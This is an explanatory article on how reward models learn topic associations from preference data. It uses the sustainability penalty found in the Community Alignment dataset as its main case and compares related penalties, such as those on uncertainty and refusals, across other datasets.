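# How reward models carry learned topic associations to prompts where the topic matters, and the case of environmental sustainability

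## Reward models, preference data and learned associations

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, meant to predict how much people would like that answer. Developers use reward models to steer chatbots and other language models, in a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train the reward model on preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers each and a label recording which answer a person preferred. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this data as a proxy. Developers need one because nobody can write human preferences down as an exact formula for a computer to optimise.

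*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reprints one such comparison from Community Alignment, a public preference dataset. A user asked for stylish outfit ideas for a formal event. One answer suggested a black tuxedo with a white shirt and a bow tie. The other began by saying that sustainability should come first in fashion, even for formal events, and advised the user to rent something or try thrift shops. The annotator who compared the answers chose the tuxedo answer.

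The sensible lesson is that an answer which supplies the outfits the user asked for is better than one which changes the subject. A reward model that learned this would also give a lower score to an answer about tax that digressed into football. But the same comparison fits other lessons equally well, such as that renting is worse than buying, that a preachy tone is worse than a friendly one, or that any mention of sustainability makes an answer worse, whatever the question. The label records which answer was chosen but not why, so it cannot distinguish between these lessons. Whether thousands of such comparisons would rule out the bad lessons depends on what else is in the dataset.

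### Where a preference dataset comes from

Movva and colleagues break the making of a preference dataset into three steps, each with its own probability distribution. With x for the prompt and A and B for the two answers, the probability of finding a given example in the data is

Pr(x) · Pr(A, B | x) · Pr(label | A, B, x)

The prompt distribution, Pr(x), describes which questions people ask. Annotators often write the prompts themselves, so the dataset reflects their interests. If hardly anyone asks how to dress with a low environmental impact, the data will contain few comparisons on that question.

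The answer distribution, Pr(A, B | x), describes which answers the annotators get to compare. Language models usually write these answers, and the way they are generated strongly affects how they differ. PRISM, another public dataset, draws its answers from 21 language models at a setting that makes their output more random. Its paired answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment instead uses a single model, told to write four candidates with "diverse values", and its answers differ more in topic. This is probably why a short lecture on sustainability was paired with an answer about a tuxedo. Movva and colleagues call the features on which paired answers differ measurable preferences. If both answers always agree on some point, the dataset holds no information about whether people care about it.

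The label distribution, Pr(label | A, B, x), describes how likely each answer is to win. It depends on the annotators' tastes and values, their instructions and the design of the screen they use. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of work in which language models supply the labels instead, largely to save money. Some projects collect graded judgements, such as an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that almost everyone reduces these to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

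A dataset can go wrong at any one of these steps even if the others are done well. If the prompts leave out a kind of question, the dataset will contain no judgments about it, however carefully annotators compare the pairs they see.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

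P(A preferred to B given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the reward the model gives answer A. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, A's chance is about 88%; if it is 2 lower, A's chance is about 12%.

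Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. For each comparison, training computes a loss, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and it minimizes the average. If the reward model scores the tuxedo and thrift shop responses equally, the loss on that example is 0.69. If the tuxedo response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. The formula doesn't specify what should produce the difference. Rewarding a response for naming actual clothes would lower the loss, and so would penalizing it for the word "sustainability".

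The formula has a further property that matters for everything below: any part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone drops out. Suppose the reward is the sum of a part f(x), which ignores the answer, and a part g(x, y), which depends on the prompt and on the answer y. Then

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = f(x) + g(x, A) − f(x) − g(x, B) = g(x, A) − g(x, B)

A reward model could add ten points to every answer to a prompt about fashion without changing its predictions of which answer people will prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. They note that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same best language model under the usual training objective.

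Rewards are therefore comparable only between answers to the same prompt. If an answer about recycling scores 3 under one prompt and 1 under another, the difference means nothing by itself. It also follows that the prompt can affect a prediction only by changing how much the properties of the answer count. A reward model may correctly represent that a question concerns ecology, but this affects which answer scores higher only if it changes how much the model rewards an answer for discussing ecology.

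*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a pairwise model, which reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this pairwise model. Other reward models write a verdict in words. All of these models could learn the wrong lesson from the tuxedo comparison, but the risk is easiest to state precisely for a model that gives each answer a single score.

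### Features, main effects and interactions

A feature is any describable property of an answer, such as mentioning sustainability, using a list or running to 300 words. A learned association is the rise or fall in reward that a reward model has learned to give for a feature. Movva and colleagues point out that their method finds features that correlate with annotators' decisions, and that a model can learn such a correlation whether or not the feature caused those decisions. Length is a familiar example. Liu and colleagues observe that if the longer answer wins 80% of the comparisons in a dataset, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

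The cleanest way to see an association is with a matched pair: two answers to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. The tuxedo comparison is far from matched, since its answers differ in topic, tone and usefulness all at once. Imagine instead two equally concrete answers, one of which also stresses sustainability. The difference in reward between them, under prompt x, can be written as

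b + c(x)

The number b is the main effect, the part of the feature's influence that is the same for every prompt. The term c(x) is the interaction, the part that depends on the prompt. In an invented example, a reward model with b = −1.5 and no interaction gives the sustainability answer an 18% chance of winning, both when the user wants a formal outfit and when the user has asked for clothes with a low environmental impact. The second figure is clearly too low. To correct it, c(x) must be positive for that prompt and large enough to outweigh b.

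The lead may also be positive but too small. With c(x) = 2 on the low-impact prompt, the sustainability answer leads by 0.5 and has a 62% chance of winning. The ranking is correct, but the lead should be larger if nearly everyone would choose that answer. A penalty that persists can therefore make the wrong answer win or only reduce the right answer's lead, and a test that counts only correct rankings would miss the second effect.

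The division between b and c(x) needs a convention because a constant can always be moved from one to the other. Usually, b is the average influence over some set of prompts, so the interaction c(x) averages zero over that set. If the set is a training dataset whose prompts seldom call for the topic, b will be close to the penalty on prompts that do not call for it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the reward for whole answers into a "prompt-free" and a "prompt-related" part. It chooses the prompt-free gap between two answers so that the remaining gap favours neither answer on average over the prompts that could have produced them. This is the closest published equivalent to the division into main effect and interaction, although it does not isolate any one feature.

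Liu and colleagues make a related distinction between contextual signals, meaning how well an answer meets the needs of the prompt, and context-free artifacts such as length or bold type. A topic does not fit neatly into either category. Bold type is decoration under nearly any prompt, so a developer might reasonably want its association to be zero everywhere. Sustainability is a digression in an answer about tuxedos but central to an answer about low-impact clothing, so setting its association to zero for every prompt would also be a mistake.

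The reward model needs to be sensitive to relevance. A prompt is relevant to a topic if a good answer would have to address that topic. For example, a town council asking how to secure its water supply for the next fifty years needs an answer that deals with sustainability, whether or not the word appears. The formal-outfit request is not relevant in this sense. In another comparison that Movva and colleagues reprint, a user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the rejected answer named environmental concerns and the emissions saved by not commuting. This case falls in between, because those points help answer the question but a good answer could leave them out. Relevance is therefore a matter of degree, and a fair test of a reward model should begin with prompts where there is little room for argument about it.

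A reward model that has learned to reward whatever answers the question will reward sustainability content only when the user asks for it. It can therefore have the right interaction between prompt and topic without any special knowledge of sustainability. In practice, this interaction is much the same as the sensible lesson from the tuxedo comparison.

### The question, and two problems that resemble it

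Developers use the finished reward model to train the policy, which is the language model that writes the answers. They adjust the policy towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. They may also leave the policy unchanged and use the reward model to select the highest-scoring of several answers it has written.

In either case the score has to be right for prompts unlike those in the preference data. The central question is whether a penalty that a reward model learned where a topic was irrelevant persists where the topic is relevant. Movva and colleagues found that answers stressing sustainability were strongly dispreferred in Community Alignment, which they attribute to prompts that did not call for such answers. They warn developers that the penalty could persist where sustainability is relevant, but they did not test for this.

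A penalty on relevant prompts could also arise simply because the annotators dislike the topic. People who are tired of environmental advice might reject it even in an answer to a question about the environment. The reward model would then reflect their preferences accurately, and any problem would lie in whose preferences the developer chose to collect. On the tuxedo prompt, annotators would reject the environmental advice whether they disliked the topic or found it irrelevant. Only relevant prompts can distinguish the two explanations, because there annotators who objected only to the digression would choose the answer that addresses the topic. If a dataset has few such prompts, its labels are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and other evidence is needed, such as what the annotators say about their own views.

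Mislabelled data is a different problem. In LMArena, a dataset of votes by people who compare chatbots online, Movva and colleagues found that users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A developer who wants a safe model has reason to treat those labels as wrong and can reverse them. But the label on the tuxedo comparison is right, and reversing it would train the reward model to score a lecture above the outfits the user asked for. The data would still lack comparisons in which sustainability belongs in the answer.

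## Sustainability in the Community Alignment dataset

The tuxedo comparison comes from a dataset built to record how people disagree about values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) began with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read everyday chatbot requests, from travel recommendations to wedding toasts, and picked a favourite among four answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models gave answers from a narrow part of that range, and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

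Language models also write the answers that annotators compare, so this uniformity limits what a preference dataset can measure. When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a single model to write several answers at once and make them differ in values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in a set makes a second of that kind less likely. With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose to 60%.

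They used this method to build Community Alignment. The version they describe in February 2026 contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and about two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Each conversation ran for two to four turns, and at every turn the annotator chose the best of four answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote all the answers. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, or 67 comparisons. Annotators also wrote a reason for their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

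Llama drafted 1,146 of the prompts, on uses such as editing, recommendations, travel plans and career advice, with instructions to avoid politics, physical health and several other sensitive subjects. Annotators wrote the rest. The researchers asked them to talk to the model about something important to them, and suggested work, religion, family, relationships, politics or culture. Neither list mentions the environment. Annotators could still raise it, but the design did not ensure that many would.

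### How sustainability gets into the answers

The model received a standing instruction to write answers "that represent diverse values", but the values were not specified. Under the same instruction, each answer had to be self-contained and leave out openings such as "From Y perspective". In the first turn of a conversation, the model wrote three answers this way and a fourth, default answer with only the instruction to be short while still answering fully. In later turns, it wrote all four answers under the diverse-values instruction.

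A request for a formal outfit does not raise much disagreement about values, so a model told to express diverse values has to introduce them itself. It can write one answer around elegance, another around thrift and another around the environment. The instruction does not require these values to be relevant to the request. Zhang and colleagues give an example of this with other values. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", Llama encouraged productivity in one answer and offered to break the task into smaller pieces. In another it recommended self-care and perhaps some meditation, and in a third it suggested giving in to the feeling and enjoying it.

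Llama often mentioned sustainability without being told to, which is not surprising because environmental concern is an obvious value for a model to choose. The researchers describe values partly with a scale from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One end of that scale is "self-expression values". Under the definition they used to score answers, these values give high priority to environmental protection, along with gender equality and participation in decisions. Language models tend towards that end of the scale even without special instruction.

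Generating answers this way suits the purpose of the dataset, but an answer that stresses a value often also drifts from the request. In the first turn, it competes with a default answer that the model wrote simply to be complete. An annotator who picks the default answer may be rejecting either the value or the drift from the request.

### How the penalty was measured

Movva and colleagues, who include Milli from the Community Alignment team, wanted to find out which features predict annotators' choices without guessing the features in advance. They kept only the English conversations and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding.

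The first step finds the ways in which paired answers differ. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other:

d = e(A) − e(B)

The result, d, contains information about how the answers differ, but not in a form people can read. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that converts d into a much shorter description and is trained to rebuild d from it. The description has 32 numbers, z₁ to z₃₂, of which only about four are nonzero on average. Because so few are used for any one pair, each number tends to represent a difference that a person can recognise. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, a negative value means that B has more, and zero means that the pair does not differ on it.

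The choice of 32 numbers is a judgment call. With 128, the autoencoder found 72 distinct features in Community Alignment rather than 24, although many of the extra numbers duplicated each other. A feature from the shorter list may therefore combine things that a longer list would separate, such as advice on second-hand clothes and on green web hosting.

The second step describes each feature in words. OpenAI's GPT-5 read five pairs in which the feature was especially strong and proposed a short description of how the answers differed. The researchers repeated this to get five candidate descriptions, then tested each one on 300 other pairs. For each pair, a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, judged which answer, if either, fitted the description better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values. The researchers kept the description with the highest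 fidelity and discarded features for which even that correlation was not statistically significant. In Community Alignment, 31 of the 32 features passed. Average fidelity over all seven datasets in the study was 0.33, so the descriptions convey the general idea of a feature but miss much of its variation. The sustainability feature's description was "emphasizes environmental sustainability and eco-friendly options".

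The third step relates the features to the labels, one feature at a time, with a logistic regression:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the two answers, and the regression estimates α, β and γ. It includes length because annotators in many datasets favour longer answers, so a feature that merely correlates with length could otherwise look important. A negative β means that the answer with more of the feature tends to lose.

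Because β is hard to interpret, the researchers also report a win-rate change. They drop the pairs in which the feature is zero, set z to 1 in the remaining pairs if answer A has more of the feature and to 0 if B has more, and refit the regression. The win-rate change is the average change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it goes from having less of the feature than the other answer to having more, with the difference in length held fixed. This is a stronger contrast than comparing an answer that has the feature with a pair in which neither answer has it.

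### The result

Emphasis on sustainability had a win-rate change of −34 points and was active in 13% of pairs. If a pair is otherwise evenly balanced, the answer with more emphasis on sustainability wins about 33% of the time and the other about 67% (calculated from the definition above). This was the largest negative effect of any topic in the dataset. Only two features had a larger one, and both concern format. Annotators disliked prose where they could have had a list or a template.

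A Bradley-Terry reward model that reproduced those odds would score the sustainability answer about 0.7 lower than its rival, since σ(−0.7) is about 0.33. This penalty is roughly half the one in the previous section's invented example. Other qualities of an answer can outweigh it, but it is large enough to decide many close comparisons. The −34 comes from a regression on annotators' choices, and a reward model trained on the same data might learn a larger or smaller penalty, or one that varies with the prompt.

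Two results suggest that the method picks up real patterns. On Community Alignment, a regression on all the features improved on guessing by about 70% as much as a fine-tuned reward model did (calculated from the reported scores). Movva and colleagues also checked the features against the reasons annotators had written, which the method does not use. In 60% of 5,000 pairs, the annotator's reason mentioned at least one feature that the autoencoder had marked as active, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. However, this check does not test whether the annotator liked or disliked the feature, so a reason that welcomed sustainability advice and one that called it tiresome would both count as matches.

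The finding rests on this one method. The researchers also ran Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier technique in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles to explain the choices. It tended to return broad principles, such as answering the question directly, and missed the penalty on sustainability. This does not contradict the finding, but a developer using the earlier technique would not have noticed the penalty.

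### Three rejected answers and a paella

Movva and colleagues attribute the penalty to sustainability being irrelevant to the prompts, and they offer three comparisons in which the sustainability answer lost as support for this interpretation. They suggest that developers generate answers that would help keep the penalty from spreading to prompts where sustainability is relevant.

The tuxedo comparison fits well, since the rejected answer opened with a principle when the user wanted ideas for what to wear. The second comparison also fits, but less well. A beginner asked for help building a website from scratch. The chosen answer began with the site's purpose, content and audience. The rejected answer advised the user to consider the environmental impact of an online presence before building anything, and to pick a hosting company that runs on renewable energy. This advice was partly relevant,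 because choosing a host is a real step in building a website, but it was a poor place to start for someone who may not have known what a host is.

The third comparison, about the growth of remote work, is harder to explain in this way. Both answers address the question by naming a single factor, which is personal wellbeing and work-life balance in the chosen answer and environmental concerns in the rejected one. The annotator may have thought, reasonably, that more people work from home to improve their own lives than to help the climate. In that case the rejected answer lost because it named a less important factor, so the choice would still reflect a judgment about relevance, in a loose sense. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the annotator preferred to read about wellbeing.

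Three examples cannot show what is typical of 13% of a large dataset, especially when the researchers picked them from cases in which the answer that emphasized sustainability more lost. If that answer wins about a third of the time, there must be many cases in which it won, and those would be at least as informative. They might be mostly prompts about the environment, which would support the researchers' interpretation, or they might be spread across all kinds of prompts.

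One annotator's written reason suggests what such a case could look like. The answer described a historic restaurant in Barcelona that makes its traditional paella from organic, locally sourced ingredients, and the annotator praised it for the sustainable sourcing. Movva and colleagues print this as an example of a mismatch between an annotator's reason and the strongest feature in the pair, which here was cultural or international framing. It is therefore little direct evidence about the −34, but it shows that an annotator could welcome environmental content in an ordinary recommendation. The user presumably wanted somewhere to eat, and the answer named a restaurant before mentioning how it sources its food. The answer to the fashion question instead put the principle first and treated the clothes as an application of it.

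### Irrelevance or dislike

The other explanation is that many annotators may not want to read about sustainability. Movva and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because 75% of the annotators identify as centre or left-leaning. That figure seems to exclude annotators who did not state a position. Totals calculated from the country tables that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, which include annotators recruited after the analysis, show that people in the centre or on the left make up about 48% of all annotators and about 74% of those who placed themselves on the political scale. About 36% of all annotators declined to answer or said that they did not think of themselves in these terms. People on the left alone make up about 42% of those who placed themselves on the scale.

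Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence, because political identity is only loosely related to what people want from a chatbot. Someone who supports strict climate policy may not want to hear about it while choosing a dinner jacket.

The annotators' choices provide a better test. Movva and colleagues compared a regression with one coefficient for all annotators to one whose coefficient can differ between groups. For sustainability, the second regression fit significantly better when they grouped annotators by politics (p = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷) and by country (p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁴). Sustainability does not appear among the features that differed significantly by age, gender or education. If annotators had objected only to digressions, there would be little reason for their politics to matter, so taste probably plays some part. How large a part is unclear, because a p-value does not measure the size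 of a difference, and in a large dataset even a small difference can produce a very small p-value. The published table gives neither the size of the differences nor their direction.

The researchers also estimated how much individual annotators vary, assuming that each has a personal coefficient drawn from a normal distribution. For sustainability the mean was −0.28 and the standard deviation 0.22, which puts it among the five features on which annotators differed most. Zero is 0.28 / 0.22 ≈ 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so under this model about 10% of annotators favour answers that emphasise sustainability and the rest disfavour them. The paper does not report this share, but the same calculation for prose over lists gives 19%, close to the 18% it reports for that feature.

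Political taste alone can't easily explain a figure of 90%. Only about a quarter of the annotators who gave their political position are on the right, so most of those who marked these answers down must be in the centre, on the left or unaligned. People of different politics could all mark an answer down because sustainability is irrelevant to the prompt, or because they dislike moral advice that nobody asked for. That dislike is a taste too, but it has little to do with the environment. It would also predict something different for a reward model, because annotators who have it should not object to sustainability in an answer to someone who asked about it.

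The survey that preceded the dataset offers weak support for taste as an explanation. Across everyday prompts, people's preferences centred on balanced answers, while the language models' answers leaned towards self-expression values. On average, people wanted less emphasis on these values than the models gave. But self-expression values combine environmental protection with several other causes, and the survey did not measure them separately.

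The tests and instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators are compatible with both explanations. During training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. In one example, the prompt asked for a school science essay, and the other answers were about booking a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Annotators who failed two or more of these tests were removed from the project. Those who stayed had therefore shown that they would reject an irrelevant answer, at least in obvious cases. But the instructions also told annotators to judge by their own preferences, values and interests and to ignore what anyone else might value. An annotator who rejected a relevant answer out of irritation with environmentalism would have been following those instructions.

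Differences between annotators may also reflect differences between their prompts. Annotators wrote many of the prompts themselves, and those who care about the environment may well have asked about it more often. Sustainability would then have been relevant in more of their conversations, which would raise their coefficients even if everyone judged relevance the same way. The dataset offers a partial solution because at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, and comparing annotators on the same prompt would hold relevance fixed. If politics still predicted who rejected the sustainability answer, taste would be the better explanation for that difference. Explaining the average penalty would also require prompts where sustainability is relevant, such as "How can I make a sustainable small garden?", which Zhang and colleagues use in a separate experiment on fine-tuned models.

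### What else the coefficient may contain

The regression finds a correlation, and answers that emphasize sustainability tend to have other properties that annotators dislike, the most important of which is probably indirectness. Another feature in the same dataset, giving concrete, practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic one, raises the predicted win rate by 36 points. The rejected answers about fashion and websites both lack this feature, because they raise an ethical consideration before giving any help. Each of the main regressions includes only one feature and length, so part of the −34 may be a penalty for putting a principle before the help the user wanted.

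Some evidence suggests that the penalty on sustainability is more than this. Movva and colleagues also entered the ten strongest features of Community Alignment into a single regression, which tests whether each feature predicts choices beyond what the other nine predict. All ten remained significant in one such analysis, and nine did in another. Sustainability has the fourth-largest win-rate change in the dataset, so it was very likely among the ten and probably kept some predictive power of its own. The researchers do not report how much smaller its coefficient became.

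However, answers that leave out social justice, the environment, and AI and data, a neighbouring feature, gain only 5 points. One might expect a larger gain if any mention of the environment put annotators off, although the comparison is rough because the feature covers several themes. The result still fits the paella case and suggests that annotators object mainly to answers that make sustainability their central message. A reward model could learn that distinction from the data, or it could learn the simpler rule that environmental words lower the score.

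The analysis also covers only English, so the −34 leaves out the two thirds of comparisons in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. The penalty could be larger or smaller in those languages. The English comparisons should come mostly from annotators in the United States and India, because those in the other three countries worked in their own languages, so the difference by country may largely be a difference between these two. Zhang and colleagues found that some models' answers express different values in Hindi, so the share of answers that raise sustainability may also differ by language.

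Finally, the regression fits a single coefficient to all the prompts, and the autoencoder is given only the answers. In the notation b + c(x), the analysis estimates roughly b, the feature's average influence over the prompts in the data, and leaves c(x) unknown. As an invented example, suppose 5% of the pairs involved prompts that called for sustainability. If emphasising sustainability raised an answer's win rate by 42 points on those prompts and lowered it by 38 points on the rest, the average effect would be −34 points. The average would be the same if the emphasis lowered the win rate by 34 points on every prompt, including those about the environment. In the first case, the labels favour sustainability on the relevant prompts, though the reward model has few such examples to learn from. In the second, they train the reward model to penalise sustainability even when the user has asked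 about it.

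## Other topics and behaviours that preference data may wrongly penalise

Sustainability is one of well over a hundred features that Movva and colleagues describe across seven datasets. Many of these features lower an answer's chance of winning, and usually nothing is wrong with that, since annotators should mark down an answer that is vague or off the point. But a penalty can lead a reward model astray in three ways:

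- The labels suit their prompts, but the penalty may spread to prompts where the behaviour is right. Sustainability seems to belong mainly here.
- The labels record the taste of these particular annotators, which other users may not share.
- The labels favour answers that the developer should not want the model to give.

The distinction matters because the data may need different prompts, different annotators or corrected labels, depending on the problem. Some features raise more than one problem, so the table sorts the examples by the main one. Where the win-rate change is positive, the preference data penalises the opposite behaviour.

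| Main problem | Dataset | Feature of the answer | Win-rate change (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty may spread | HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| Penalty may spread | HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| Penalty may spread | Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflection instead of practical detail | −25 | 27% |
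| Annotators' taste | Community Alignment | Focuses on luxury and exclusivity | −10 | 10% |
| Annotators' taste | Community Alignment | Is optimistic and omits social and systemic critique | +12 | 10% |
| Annotators' taste | Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Undesirable label | LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Undesirable label | LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay and description | −14 | 9% |

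### Penalties that suit their prompts but may spread

HH-RLHF is a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 for training an assistant to be helpful and harmless. When two of its answers are otherwise evenly matched, annotators prefer the more hesitant one about 43% of the time (calculated from the win-rate change). They will often have been right to prefer the more confident answer, since hesitation doesn't help someone who asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. But an assistant should hesitate when it cannot know the answer, as when a user describes a lump and asks whether it is cancer. Movva and colleagues worry that a model trained on this data may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, which would fit earlier findings of overconfidence.

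The preference for direct advice over clarifying questions is milder, but it would do harm when the right advice depends on something the user has left out. For example, if a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's age or weight, the assistant should ask for those details before answering.

Other features in HH-RLHF suggest that annotators objected more to stalling than to questions. Answers that avoided generic requests to "tell me more" gained 4 points, while answers with specific details, including targeted clarifying questions, gained 6. Asking for clarification when the user's question was unclear made no difference. A reward model could learn these distinctions, but it could also learn to give a lower score to any answer with a question mark.

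HH-RLHF also contains prompts where the labels favour holding back. Answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lost 14 points. The labels therefore depend on the prompt to some extent, and a statistical test supports this. In a model that predicted the labels from numerical representations of the text, adding terms for how prompt and answer combine raised accuracy from 0.647 to 0.674, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model can learn something from these labels about when to refuse, but perhaps much less about when to admit ignorance.

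In PRISM, where annotators often discussed contentious subjects, responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering lost 10 points, while those that asserted definite opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality lost 8. These annotators seem to have wanted a substantive answer that was no more confident than the subject allowed. A penalty on uncertainty alone would miss their dislike of overconfident answers.

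In Community Alignment, the penalty on cultural or spiritual reflection is smaller than the penalty on sustainability but affects about twice as many pairs. Such reflection doesn't help a user who wants directions to the airport, but it is what a user needs when writing a eulogy or asking what a religious festival means to the people who keep it. As with sustainability, part of the penalty is probably for a lack of practical help. Answers that merely avoided a cultural or international framing gained 7 points, and those that did not emphasise tradition or heritage gained 6.

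Annotators' preferences on this feature also partly reflect taste. The difference between political groups was statistically clearer for this feature than for any other, including sustainability (p = 1.4 × 10⁻¹³). Even so, the researchers' estimates of how annotators vary (mean −0.26, standard deviation 0.21) imply that only about 11% favoured such reflection.

Nearly every theme that an answer could bring in was a disadvantage in Community Alignment. Answers that did not emphasise community ties gained 20 points, those that did not emphasise technology gained 19, and those that avoided an economic framing gained 14. Answers that emphasised wellbeing and relaxation lost 10 points. No obvious political or personal outlook would object to all of these themes as well as to sustainability and luxury. A simpler explanation is that the model, which was instructed to express diverse values, kept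 adding themes that users had not asked for. Some themes did help, though: answers that promoted traditional, cautious choices gained 17 points and those centred on time management gained 8. But the general pattern supports irrelevance as a common cause, so sustainability is probably not the only topic at risk. For example, a reward model that penalised community ties everywhere would penalise them even in advice to lonely people, who could benefit from them.

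### Penalties that record the annotators' taste

Some prompts don't give enough information to determine which answer is better. If a user asks for a hotel in Rome without giving a budget, one annotator may reasonably prefer a luxury hotel and another a guesthouse. The penalty on luxury in Community Alignment may largely reflect choices like these. Annotators don't seem to prefer thrift in general, since answers that advocated minimalist, budget-friendly choices were neither favoured nor penalised. A developer whose customers book expensive holidays would still have reason not to adopt the luxury penalty. The penalty could also carry over to prompts where the user explicitly wants luxury, such as a request for the most luxurious hotel in the city.

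A preference for answers that leave out social and systemic critique may also penalise critique where it is relevant. Many people who want help with a job application would rather not read about the labour market's problems, but a user who asks why rents have risen may need an answer that criticises housing policy. Some readers also welcome criticism in general. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and emphasised negative consequences, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured such answers.

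Movva and colleagues had trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so they could not directly match features across datasets. Instead, they chose 12 fairly general features and had GPT-5 mini judge which answer showed more of each one, in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They then estimated the win-rate changes as before. The effects in Reddit and LMArena were often in the opposite direction to those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. For example, flippant jokes raised an answer's chances of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered them in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favoured an informal tone, whereas the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it.

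How the labels were collected may explain some of this. On Reddit, readers vote on answers that other people wrote. The researchers kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Hundreds of readers who never needed the advice can upvote a joke. In HH-RLHF and PRISM, the person who judges the answer is usually the one who asked for it. The preference for jokes on Reddit may therefore have less to do with who uses the site than with the fact that most voters were judging answers to someone else's question.

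Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. Suppose, for example, that informal answers win 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 35% in another. Separate Bradley-Terry models would give informality rewards of about +0.41 and −0.62. If a single model were trained on equal numbers of comparisons from each and could not tell the datasets apart, informal answers would win 47.5% of its training comparisons and receive a reward of about −0.10, which matches neither dataset. If three quarters of the comparisons came from the first dataset, the reward would be about +0.15. Whether the model rewards or penalises informality would therefore depend on the proportions of the two datasets, which a developer may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

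A reward model may also learn to tell the datasets apart. A Reddit post rarely looks like a request to a chatbot, so the model could reward jokes only under prompts that resemble Reddit posts. In the notation used earlier, this would be an interaction c(x) that depends on the prompt's style rather than on whether the user wants a joke. Someone who described a bereavement in the style of a Reddit post might then get a joke in reply.

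### Labels that favour undesirable answers

The largest effect in LMArena is the penalty on refusals. Movva and colleagues confirmed that, in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the rejected answer had correctly refused a toxic request. Unlike Community Alignment, which may have few prompts that call for sustainability, LMArena has prompts that call for refusal, and users often chose unsafe content over the refusal.

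The researchers consider three of the five features with the largest effects in LMArena potentially unsafe. One of them is the penalty on avoiding sexual description. This could have been a side effect of the dislike of refusals, but the penalty remained when they controlled for the refusal feature and when they removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused.

The same check suggests that the refusal feature covers more than refusals. The feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. The rest may contain evasive or watered-down answers, which users have better reason to dislike than refusals.

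Some of the requests are also less clearly harmful than others. In one reprinted example, the chosen answer was a story that hinted at a sexual relationship between a woman and her dog. In another, it was a darkly comic interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten her companions. Many developers would rule out the first and allow the second. Whether to treat these labels as undesirable therefore depends on a policy about what the model should write, which can't be derived from the labels themselves.

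Annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset in the study, chose differently. In that dataset, an answer lost 34 points for fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing. A developer who mixed PKU-SafeRLHF with LMArena would train one reward model on nearly opposite preferences about refusal.

### Dialect and identity terms

The problem of penalties spreading to harmless text is older than reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that hate-speech detectors wrongly flagged harmless text containing words such as "Muslim" and "mosque", which had appeared too often in hateful training examples and too rarely in ordinary ones. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) cite in *Rejected Dialects* a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that toxicity detectors were more likely to label tweets in African American Language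 as offensive.

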